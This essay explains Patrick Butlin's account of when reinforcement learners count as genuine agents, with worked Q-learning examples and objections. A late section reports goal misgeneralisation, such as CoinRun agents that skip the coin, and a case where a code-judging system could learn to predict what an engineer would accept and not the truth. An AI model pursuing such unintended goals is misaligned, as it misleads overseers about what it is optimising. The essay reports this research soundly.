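# Patrick Butlin on reinforcement learning, functions and genuine artificial agency

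## The question Butlin asks and the theory he starts from

In machine learning, "agent" is the standard name for any system trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more reward over time. Spam filters, translation tools and image classifiers are usually trained by supervised learning instead, and they do not seem to be agents. The philosopher of mind Patrick Butlin asks whether reinforcement learners really are agents that act and have goals, or only devices that do a job. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) concludes that they typically are agents and that the products of supervised learning are not.

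The fact that engineers call reinforcement learning systems "agents" does little by itself to show that they are agents. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers already used the label in 1995, before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), so they cannot have based it on evidence about what such training produces, though the essay allows that the label may still fit. Butlin has two better reasons for taking the connection seriously. Reinforcement learning algorithms address problems of the same general form as those animals face, and psychologists and neuroscientists now use these algorithms to explain how humans and other animals learn what is valuable and choose what to do. These reasons make the association natural, but they don't explain what agency is or why a spam filter should lack it.

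Butlin completed his PhD at King's College London in 2016 and held early posts in Oxford, Antwerp and London, according to his University of Oxford staff page, *Patrick Butlin*. He is now Senior Research Lead at Eleos AI, where he works on AI consciousness, agency and welfare, after working at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Patrick Butlin*.

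Butlin develops his argument about agency in four papers. The 2022 paper proposes a condition that separates agents from everything else, and ties it to a distinction between having a goal and having a function. "Reinforcement learning and artificial agency", published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, assumes that agency comes in several forms and examines how artificial reinforcement learners relate to them. The other two papers cover newer systems, according to their abstracts on PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' work. "The agency in language agents" (2024) is about systems that combine a language model with other parts so that they can interact with an environment. It asks whether these systems are agents at all, given that they select outputs by querying a language model. "Desire in AI", forthcoming in a Routledge handbook, weighs the case for and against saying that AI systems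 have desires. Butlin has since used some of the same examples in a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, on what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad.

### Two kinds of training

In supervised learning, a system receives a set of examples, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each pairing an input with its correct output. An unknown function *f* maps each input to its output, and the task is to find a function *h* that approximates *f*. Butlin's recurring example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 and one of the early successes of deep learning. During training, AlexNet receives an image, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, and then receives the correct label. A learning algorithm compares the label with AlexNet's answer, works out how the network's connections contributed to the error, and slightly adjusts their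 strengths (the "weights"). Over many images, AlexNet becomes more likely to give the right category the highest probability.

A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It receives the current state of its environment and produces an output, which engineers call an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The new state depends on the previous state and the action, with some element of chance. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the best policy for an environment is the one with the highest expected cumulative reward.

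Butlin's example here is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and chooses from the moves a human player could make, such as pressing a joystick button. Its reward is the game score. Its designers trained it on each game separately, and training on a new game destroyed its ability to play the old one.

The "Q" stands for a function, Q(s, a), which gives the cumulative reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, assuming that the system goes on to follow its policy. DQN estimates this function and picks the action with the highest estimate. In this respect it resembles AlexNet, which also approximates a target function. But nobody gives DQN the true Q-value of the move it has just made. It observes only the immediate change in the score, and that change may be zero for a move without which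 the highest scores would be out of reach. The algorithm therefore shifts its old estimate in the direction of an error term:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move scores nothing (R = 0), γ is 0.9, the estimate for the move was 50, and the estimate for the best action in the new state is 100. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40, so the estimate for the move goes up although the score has not changed.

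Butlin draws two differences between supervised and reinforcement learning from these definitions. First, the feedback in supervised learning specifies the correct output for the input just given, whereas a reinforcement learner gets a reward and a new state and has to find out for itself which output would have been best. Second, a reinforcement learner's outputs affect its later inputs. DQN's move changes the screen it will have to respond to next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one image has no effect on which image follows, and the order of its examples doesn't matter. Butlin leaves aside a third family of methods, unsupervised learning.

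### Activity that can go well or badly

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in a very broad sense is almost everywhere, because any two things that interact causally can be said to act on each other. A glacier that grinds down a valley would be an agent in this sense. Butlin is interested in a narrower sense of agency, and he uses the glacier as an example of something that lacks it. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but it isn't supposed to achieve anything and can't do badly. Agents, by contrast, engage in what he calls norm-governed activity. A norm here is any non-arbitrary standard by which an activity can be correct or incorrect, or can go better or worse. It need not be a moral or social rule.

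On this view, such standards are necessary for agency but not sufficient. A heart can perform its biological function well or badly, yet nobody thinks it is an agent. Agents are therefore only one kind of thing to which such standards apply. Butlin reaches the same point from the idea that agents pursue goals. If something has a goal, we can judge its activity by whether it helps to achieve that goal. Goals and functions both come with standards, so he needs an account of which histories give rise to goals.

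Butlin is also looking for the most basic distinction between agents and non-agents. Much philosophical work on agency concerns human beings, who make plans, collaborate, feel emotions and reflect on their own motives, but he thinks none of this is essential to agency. He needs a theory that applies to machines as readily as to animals, and some rival accounts of minimal agency are tailored to living things. He starts from the work of the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013), partly because Dretske's theory is abstract enough to cover a neural network.

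### Dretske's three conditions

For Dretske, whose main statement of the theory is the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), an action is behaviour that thought controls, and learning is what puts thought in control. In Butlin's reconstruction, an output of type B can be an action only if three things hold:

1. The system has internal states of some type, R, that correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
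2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. The correlation between R-states and E is part of the reason why it learns this.

A particular output then counts as an action when an R-state causes it through the connection that learning set up. A system is an agent if it performs actions.

Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, which satisfies condition 1. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some red pellets and finds them palatable. The reward strengthens a causal connection between the visual state and pecking, so the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively, as condition 2 requires. The connection forms because the visual state correlates with red pellets, which satisfies condition 3. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not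 have regularly brought the bird food.

Much of what Dretske hopes to explain depends on condition 3. Before training, the bird's visual state merely carries information about red pellets. After training, the bird uses the state as an indicator of them, and Dretske holds that it now represents red pellets, or even that being in it amounts to the bird's "believing" that red pellets are in front of it. He also wants this belief to cause the pecking in virtue of its content. A state could have content and cause behaviour without the content making any difference, but here the content matters because the correlation with red pellets that underlies it helped connect the state to the behaviour.

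Critics have doubted whether the theory gives beliefs definite contents. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, considers a rat that has learned to press a bar for food when a light is on. Some state of the rat indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed the switch that controls the light, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Dretske holds that the state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. However, he offers no analysis of function, and Stich finds that intuition cannot pick out which of these the state represents. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of belief. It matters less for Butlin's purposes, since the three conditions as he states them mention correlation and learning, and a system can meet them even if nobody can say exactly what its states represent.

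### Why learning?

Butlin also reports a fundamental objection from Dennett (1991), who argued in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that Dretske gives no clear reason why learning has to establish the match between environment, internal state and behaviour. Evolution or a designer could also establish it.

The obvious reply is that without the learning requirement, far too many things would be agents. A thermostat has internal states that correlate with low temperatures and switch on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so it must contain some state that correlates with the season and causes the change. It is unappealing to say that thought governs the output in either case. Butlin rightly calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. It shows that a learning requirement gives the expected verdicts on thermostats and plants,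 but it doesn't explain why learning matters.

Butlin also suggests that the learning requirement has a rationale if agents must be autonomous, in a sense he adapts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In their standard textbook on AI, they call a system autonomous to the extent that it does not depend on its designers' knowledge. Butlin extends this to independence from whatever information shaped the system's initial form, whether through engineering or evolution. A thermostat responds to cold only because its maker knew what it should do, whereas a bird that has learned about red pellets has a disposition that neither a designer nor its ancestors' history supplied ready-made.

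This rationale may not be sufficient. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, challenges the learning requirement by distinguishing between a system's acquiring a representational state and a state's acquiring the property of being representational. An engineer might load a machine in advance with states that do not yet represent anything but will come to do so in predictable ways, and those states could then govern the machine's behaviour in virtue of their content. If that is possible, the line between what a system learns and what its maker gives it is less sharp than Dretske needs. Butlin acknowledges that fully justifying the learning requirement would take more than he offers. He grants it for the sake of argument, so his own account also depends on a requirement he has not fully justified.

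### AlexNet as a counterexample

Dretske did not expect machines to qualify as agents under his theory. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning, which nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, given that Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. Butlin's own objection to the theory is that it counts too much as agency.

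Of the argument's two premises, the one that needs more defence is that AlexNet meets all three conditions. Each step of the case for it parallels the example of the bird and its pellets. AlexNet seems to learn. It changes systematically in response to feedback, the changes improve its performance, and they happen because its designers built it to change in this way. After some training, particular patterns of activity inside the network correlate with particular kinds of image, and there may be one for pandas. The network has learned to respond to the panda pattern by giving a high probability to "panda" and low probabilities to the other categories. It has learned this because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, since training tends to preserve weights that lead from that pattern to the correct label.

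The other premise is that AlexNet is not an agent. Together, the premises entail that a system can satisfy Dretske's conditions without being an agent, so the conditions are not sufficient for agency. They could still be necessary, and Butlin keeps the idea that an agent's responses must come from learning.

A defender of Dretske could resist the first premise, perhaps by denying that a probability assigned to a label is behaviour in the relevant sense. That would need an independent account of behaviour, and Butlin states his version of the theory only in terms of outputs. The second premise is easier to challenge. Butlin supports it by saying that AlexNet pursues no goal and that it would be unnatural to call it an agent. It does perform the function of classifying images, but the heart performs a function too. This argument appeals to an intuition that most people probably share, though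 someone with a very thin notion of agency could reply that labelling a panda is a small action and that AlexNet is a very simple agent. The claim about goals can't establish the premise alone, because a theory of agency is supposed to help settle whether AlexNet has a goal or merely a function.

The counterexample is best read as a challenge to find a principled difference that supports the intuition. DQN, the game player, also satisfies Dretske's conditions, so his theory puts it in the same class as the image classifier. Butlin looks for the difference in the learning process, and in whether it is sensitive to what an output makes possible later.

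## Butlin's condition for minimal agency, tested on cases

To do well in most environments, a reinforcement learner has to learn not only which outputs bring the most immediate reward but also how to reach states from which high rewards are available. This requires it to exploit the effect of its outputs on its later inputs. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, meaning that the system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over an episode (a sequence of interactions with the environment). AlexNet's outputs can't be instrumental, because they have no effect on the images that follow. Butlin adds that AlexNet couldn't learn to use such effects even if they existed, because its learning algorithm doesn't account for what comes next.

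### The Instrumental view

Butlin turns this contrast into a definition, which he calls the "Instrumental view". An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two clauses:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and it does so as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

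An input-output-input contingency is a fact about what tends to follow when the system responds to a certain input with a certain output, such as which screen appears after DQN moves left. In reinforcement learning, the "specific form of feedback" is reward.

Butlin's definition states a single condition on how a system came to respond as it does, and he warns against reading its clauses as separate requirements for learning and instrumental behaviour. Either feature can occur alone. AlexNet has learned to respond selectively, but its outputs are not instrumental. A robot that a programmer has equipped to move efficiently through one maze produces instrumental outputs but has learned nothing. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the robot's moves would have both features, since it would have learned its responses and they would take it through the maze. It would still fail the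 test, because the learning itself has to be sensitive to what outputs make possible, and the network's training did not depend on where its moves lead.

### How Q-learning passes credit back

DQN's temporal difference error, R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), shows how an algorithm can meet this condition. The middle term, γQ(s′, a′), lets an output gain value from the state it leads to.

A small environment with invented rewards can serve as an illustration. In state s1, action a3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a2 gives no reward and leads to s2. In s2, action a4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the step size is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate by half of the error.

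| Pass through a2 and a4 | Error for a2 in s1 | New Q(s1, a2) | Error for a4 in s2 | New Q(s2, a4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Second | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

The error for a4 has no middle term because the episode is over. After the second pass, the estimate for a2 is 2.25. The estimate for a3 can never rise above 1, so the system now favors a2, although a2 has never directly produced a reward. With more passes, the estimate for a2 approaches 9. If γ were 0, the estimate for a2 would stay at 0 and the system would settle on a3.

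The system also has to try a2 often enough to find this out. If it tries a3 first, the estimate for a3 rises to 0.5 while the estimate for a2 is still 0, and a system that always chose the action with the highest estimate would never reach s2. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem in an early version of DQN by making some choices random. They lowered the share of random choices from 100% to 10% over the first million frames of training. They also stored the system's experience as records of state, action, reward and next state, and trained the network on random samples of these records. Each record contains the kind of input-output-input sequence that Butlin's definition mentions.

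### Which learning systems qualify

Butlin applies the definition to several other methods from the reinforcement learning literature.

| System | Agent? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | Its updates pass credit for a reward back to earlier outputs |
| R-Max | Yes | It learns a model of its environment and uses it to look ahead |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | It learns to favour outputs that high total reward tends to follow |
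| Planner with a supplied model | No | It looks ahead but does not learn |
| Bandit system | Not generally | It learns, but its outputs do not change the state it faces |
| AlexNet | No | It learns only from the correct answer to each separate input |

As it explores, R-Max fills in one look-up table with the state to expect after each action in each state, and another with the reward to expect in each state. It then calculates the consequences of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the most rewarding sequence. In the illustration, it would compare total rewards of 1 and 10 and choose a2. R-Max calculates forward through a sequence of actions when it chooses, whereas Q-learning carries information about reward backwards through the sequence. Much of R-Max's sensitivity to instrumental value therefore comes from how it reasons with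 what it has learned, and Butlin counts that reasoning as part of the process.

A planner could run the same calculation on the same tables and make the same choice. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because the programmer wrote the tables, which leaves it with little autonomy. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, instead holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. That criterion seems to include the planner and exclude Q-learning, which estimates how good an action is without modelling its outcomes.

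Monte Carlo control is a harder case for the wording of the definition. It works only in environments with an end state. The system follows a fixed policy through many episodes, records the total reward that came after each action in each state, and averages the totals. It then shifts its policy towards the actions with higher averages and repeats the process. In the illustration, it would credit a2 with the later reward of 10 after a single episode, without using the fact that a2 leads to s2. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the states that actions lead to affect the totals and so influence learning. On this reading, input-output-input contingencies must affect how the system learns, but the system does not need to represent them.

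In a bandit problem, a system has to find the best of several actions, each of which gives a random reward from its own range. Because the state never changes, the system's actions have no effects on later inputs for it to exploit. One could object that a bandit system may try an unfamiliar action to gain information that will improve its later choices, which looks like a kind of instrumental value. Butlin's definition doesn't cover this kind, since it concerns how outputs change what the system will face, and he says such systems are "not generally" agents, which leaves some room for exceptions.

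### Before and after training

A reinforcement learner often starts by choosing at random. Engineers sometimes stop the training once the system performs well enough, and it then follows a fixed policy. Is it an agent at either stage?

Butlin prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, though he sees some attraction in defining them as things with the capacity to learn instrumental behaviour. The capacity definition implies that an untrained DQN is already an agent and that a frozen one has ceased to be one. Butlin instead counts an output as an action only if the system produces it because of a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. A system therefore becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and a frozen system is still an agent because past learning still explains its outputs. His definition also seems to imply that the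 10% of moves that DQN went on making at random were not actions, even late in training. Butlin can accept this, since he holds that not everything an agent does is an action.

He gives two reasons for this approach. The first is that a system's history can ground standards for whether its activity goes well or badly, an idea he develops into a theory of goals. The second is that agents are interesting because they can act, so a theory of agency should be built on a theory of action.

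The second reason doesn't yet show that history matters, because one could define actions by their present causes, such as reasoning in the moment. Butlin replies that such an account has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons, and DQN's reasons resemble those of systems like R-Max that do reason in the moment. This is a good reply to anyone who already believes that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, but a critic who thinks that only systems like R-Max are agents can accept putting the two networks in the same category.

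### The supervised mimic

Some people argue that agency can't depend on reinforcement learning, because supervised learning can reproduce the behaviour of any reinforcement learner. If we know which action the reinforcement learner takes in each state, we can train a mimic on those state-action pairs.

Butlin holds that the mimic is not an agent. He admits that Dretske's conditions can't justify this verdict, since AlexNet satisfies them too. Instrumentality alone can't justify it either, because the mimic's outputs are also instrumental in a sense. The original system produces them for their instrumental value, and the mimic produces them because the original does. Butlin argues that the two systems differ because sensitivity to instrumental value is built into the original's learning algorithm. That sensitivity helped shape how the original developed, so it helps to explain what the system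 does now. In the mimic's case, instrumental value affected only the origin of the training data. As far as the mimic's own learning is concerned, instrumental value is only an interpretation of the target function.

Chess offers a close real-world parallel. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes neural networks that learned chess by supervised learning from 15 billion move evaluations produced by Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations. The largest networks reached grandmaster level against humans without explicit search. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned by playing millions of games against itself (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). Butlin's view implies that AlphaZero is an agent and that the supervised networks are not, although both play very strong chess. The parallel is imperfect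 because Stockfish is not a reinforcement learner but something closer to a planner, so the networks may be copying something that is not an agent on Butlin's view either.

A defender of the mimic could argue that the process that produced its behaviour includes the training of the original system. That training involved learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, so the mimic would seem to satisfy the wording of both clauses. To exclude the mimic, Butlin has to restrict the process to the learning and reasoning that shaped the mimic itself. But an engineer could copy DQN's trained weights onto a second machine. Butlin's claims about agency concern particular implementations, not algorithms in the abstract, and the new implementation has never learned anything. It would be odd to deny that it is an agent when the frozen original is one, so it is natural to say that the copy inherits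 the history of its weights. Butlin then has to explain why copying weights passes on the relevant history but copying behaviour does not. He could say that the copied weights were produced by learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, whereas the mimic's were produced by a different kind of learning. That answer is consistent with his view, but it makes agency depend on a fine distinction between two ways of reproducing the same behaviour.

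### Swampman and the cost of history

Swampman, a familiar example in the philosophy of mind, is a perfect replica of a living adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp. It would walk, talk and make breakfast just as the human does, but it has never learned anything. Butlin thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. However, it could begin to learn from the consequences of what it does, and some of its outputs would then become actions.

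Many people will find this hard to believe, since nothing about Swampman's present condition sets it apart from an ordinary person. The mimic raises the same difficulty in a more realistic case. If it matches the reinforcement learner in every possible state, no behavioural test can tell them apart, and we can identify the agent only from the training records. Butlin's distinction then does not help predict what either system will do. Training history is more useful for prediction when the match is imperfect, because a supervised network only approximates its target and may behave differently in states that its training examples left out. But Butlin's account is meant to explain why a system produces its outputs, and two systems can produce the same outputs for different reasons. A critic who cares only about present behaviour will disagree with him mainly about whether that difference should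 settle which system is an agent.

### Supervised learning inside reinforcement learning

Butlin's argument also assumes that reinforcement learning and supervised learning are distinct. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, a draft paper on what AI implies about human learning, argues that supervised learning drives a surprisingly wide range of AI systems, including those that play games. He doesn't discuss Butlin, so the challenge to this assumption is an inference from his argument.

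In a game such as chess, the raw signal is a win or a loss after a long series of moves, which doesn't show which moves were good. According to Rothschild, temporal difference learning turns this into a supervised problem by training the system to predict how promising its position is. The targets for these predictions are either the final result or the system's own later estimates. Once the system predicts well, it can use its predictions to choose moves.

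The illustration fits this description, since on the second pass the algorithm reduced the gap between its estimate for a2, which was 0, and the target of 4.5. DQN reduces such gaps with gradient descent, the same general method that adjusts AlexNet's weights. If supervised learning can't produce agents, and DQN learns by supervised learning, it seems to follow that DQN is not an agent.

The argument fails because the algorithm computed the target of 4.5 from the value of the state that a2 had led to, rather than receiving it as a label. Information about the effects of outputs enters through this computation. Mnih and colleagues note that DQN's targets depend on the network's own weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before learning begins. They add that the action the system currently ranks highest can affect its later training data. If that action is to move left,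 most of its new experience will come from the left-hand side of the screen. Rothschild grants that architectures with supervised components are not, as whole systems, instances of supervised learning. Butlin's distinction holds if it applies to the whole arrangement that generates targets and experience, and not to the rule that adjusts the weights.

The labels "supervised" and "reinforcement" can't decide every case. Two networks could learn from the same stored records of another player's games, one by copying the player's moves and the other by applying the Q-learning update to the recorded states, actions and rewards. Neither affects its own inputs during training. The copier is a mimic and fails Butlin's test. The Q-learner seems to pass, because information about what follows each action influences its learning and the algorithm promotes reward over episodes. Yet Butlin also argues,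 in discussing language models, that a system can't learn to exploit the effects of its outputs unless its outputs had such effects during training. That argument counts against the Q-learner, but the definition seems the better guide, since a system can learn what an action leads to from someone else's experience.

### Autonomy and living systems

A more basic disagreement concerns whether any learning process of this kind is enough. Butlin sets aside accounts of minimal agency that focus on living things, including one that Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues published in 2009. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use that account to assess language models. It sets three conditions:

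- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** the needs of this self-maintenance determine what is good or bad for the system.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its behaviour, and regulates its exchanges with the environment according to its own norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism produces its own components and the membrane around them. Some chemicals nourish the bacterium and others would destroy it, so its constitution makes some conditions good for it and others bad. By swimming towards the sugar, it regulates its environment's effects on it in line with what is good for it. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a self-sustaining network of habits can also ground agency, as metabolism can. But they see the fact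 that engineers impose the loss functions and reinforcements used to train language models as a reason against counting these models as agents.

The same reasoning would probably exclude DQN. Its designers chose the game score as its reward, it does nothing to maintain itself, and losing a game doesn't threaten its existence. It is less clear whether DQN lacks interactional asymmetry, because its moves affect what it faces next. Butlin's definition, as he states it, requires learning, so the bacterium fails it if evolution alone produced its response to sugar. Each account can therefore count something as an agent that the other excludes.

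Both sides require autonomy but mean different things by it. Butlin means independence from the information that shaped a system's initial form. He could point out that a bird doesn't choose what it finds rewarding either, because evolution made the pellets palatable. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the bird will die if it doesn't eat, so food matters to it in a way that points don't matter to DQN. This difference is real, but it counts against Butlin only if minimal agency requires something to be at stake for the agent, and his account is designed to avoid that requirement.

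In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem for the 2009 account. They argue that whether a system has each of the properties the account proposes depends on a chosen frame of reference, so there is no frame-independent fact about which systems are agents. Butlin's account may face a similar problem, since his verdict on the mimic depends on whether the original system's training counts as part of the process that produced the mimic.

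## Functions, goals and acting for reasons

Butlin's condition for agency concerns a system's history, which he thinks also explains why an agent's activity can succeed or fail. The basic idea comes from the philosophy of biology, where it helps explain how a heart can have the function of pumping blood although nobody designed it to.

### Functions from selection and learning

On the selected-effects theory, the function of a part is the activity for which natural selection preserved it. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a zebra's stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. The theory explains why zebras have stripes today by referring to the stripes' past effects. Stripes deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. The theory also accounts for malfunction, because a trait's function depends on its history and not on whether the trait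 can still perform it. A failing heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood.

Larry Wright proposed a simpler theory in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Wright held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Butlin repeats a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. A leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the leak, so Wright's theory implies that releasing gas is the leak's function. But a leak isn't supposed to do anything, and it wouldn't have malfunctioned if the gas had been harmless.

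Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who responds to such cases by listing particular processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, restates this as the system producing the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Butlin adds that learning mechanisms come from natural selection or design, so they have functions too. He takes this as a further reason to think that what they produce is subject to standards.

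Some philosophers doubt that learning is similar enough to selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) applies a general account of selection to learning and concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not.

 

Garson extends the selected-effects theory to trial and error, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry is more likely to bring its father. This extension faces a counterexample like the gas hose. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion isn't the function of their hardness. The problem matters for neural networks because training adjusts a single set of weights rather than selecting among competing networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, so its argument depends on the comparison between training and selection. Butlin depends on that comparison less, because Shea's account,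 which he uses, counts learning itself as a source of functions.

Butlin thinks selection and learning share an abstract structure with five elements. The table shows these elements in natural selection and in his two main examples.

| Element | Natural selection | Training AlexNet | Training DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity with features that persist or change | A population | The network | The network |
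| Environment | The organisms' surroundings | The set of labelled images | The game |
| Inputs | The conditions each generation faces | An image | The screen |
| Outputs | The effects of the organisms' traits | Probabilities for the categories | A move |
| Feedback | The number of offspring | The correct label | The change in score and the next screen |

### From functions to goals

Training preserved the link between AlexNet's panda pattern and the answer "panda" because that link led to correct answers. The pattern therefore has the function of producing that answer when the picture shows a panda. If a picture of a badger sets it off, it has failed to do what it is supposed to do.

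Features of DQN's network also have functions. But suppose DQN moves left, which scores nothing and brings up a screen from which it can score. It does so because similar moves in similar situations have tended to contribute to a higher total score. Butlin holds that explaining an output of the whole system by its contribution to reward over an episode attributes a goal to the system. Such explanations apply only when the learning process is sensitive to instrumental value.

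Butlin says that goals belong to whole systems because it is whole systems that interact with an environment over episodes. This can't be the only difference between goals and functions, since whole systems can have functions too. In Shea's theory, as Egan restates it, functions belong to the outputs of a system, and classifying images would be a function of AlexNet as a whole. DQN differs from AlexNet in that the explanation of its move depends on what the move makes possible later. That is also what makes DQN an agent on Butlin's view, and he intends his accounts of goals and agency to be equivalent, so that all and only agents have goals in this sense. His account of goals therefore explains why agents are subject to standards of success, but it isn't independent evidence that he has correctly identified which systems are agents.

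Butlin's account of goals doesn't cover what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. As Leonard Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a system under goal-directed control represents the value of outcomes separately from how actions lead to them, and combines the two to choose an action. Under habitual control, it learns the values of the actions themselves. DQN has a goal in Butlin's sense, although its control is closer to habitual.

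Butlin says it would support his proposal if it implied that most animals are agents while most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms are not. He doesn't carry out this important test, and its result isn't obvious. Natural selection favours organisms according to how many offspring they leave over a lifetime, much as Monte Carlo control favours actions according to the total reward that follows them. An inherited behaviour could therefore spread because of what it makes possible later in life. Butlin's learning requirement would still exclude an organism with only inherited behaviour. Yet he introduces goals as the product of "learning or selection of a particular kind", so bacteria might have goals if selection can be of the right kind.

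### What the goal is a goal of

Butlin describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to cumulative reward, which suggests that every reinforcement learner's goal is reward. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, would be more cautious. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal.

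Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong objective. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the standard example, which comes from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

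Training can fail to determine which goal a system learns, even when the feedback contains no mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. If its training labels are always right, predicting the truth and predicting what a human engineer would say are equally good policies. The two policies give different answers only when the system meets code designed to fool the engineer.

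None of these works applies the problem to Butlin, but it raises the question for him of whether a goal fixed by training history predicts what a system will do in a new environment. If the CoinRun agent's goal is the reward it received for reaching coins, it fails at that goal whenever it runs past one. This is coherent, because a goal in Butlin's sense is a standard of success, and a system can fall short of a standard, just as a heart can fail to pump. But we couldn't predict from that standard that the agent will run to the end of the level. The standard is a better guide to what would happen if training continued with the coins in their new places, since the agent would then tend to learn to collect them.

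Other facts about the training history may help predict how a system will behave. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best possible performance. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when a system approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In experiments in simple grid worlds, methods based on the second objective were also more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. So two systems with the same reward function could behave differently in a new environment because their training differed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of prediction on a larger scale, with agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each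 tested in over 250 new environments.

Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level went together throughout the CoinRun agent's training, so its history seems to support calling either one its goal. Egan raises a similar problem for Shea, using a frog that snaps at flies. The state that triggers the frog's tongue correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Shea favours nutritious flying objects because that description most directly explains how the frog gets fed. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally objective and that choosing between them reflects what theorists find convenient. Butlin has a principled reason to say instead that the goal is reward, because the learning algorithm promotes reward, but this brings back the gap between the agent's goal and its behaviour.

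A definition based on behaviour would avoid that gap. Ward counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's goal is more plausibly the end of the level. In *Representation and Agency*, a post from April 2026, Shea calls this kind of pattern "outcome-directedness" and reserves "goal-directedness" for systems with real internal representations of goals. Butlin's 2022 account requires neither a stable pattern of behaviour in new environments nor an internal representation of the goal. His goals are best understood as standards for judging whether the system's activity is successful. Predicting what the system will do next requires one of the other notions.

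### Searching forward and acting for reasons

According to the published abstract of Butlin's later article, "Reinforcement learning and artificial agency", artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and those that search forward using a model of their environment, such as R-Max, are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

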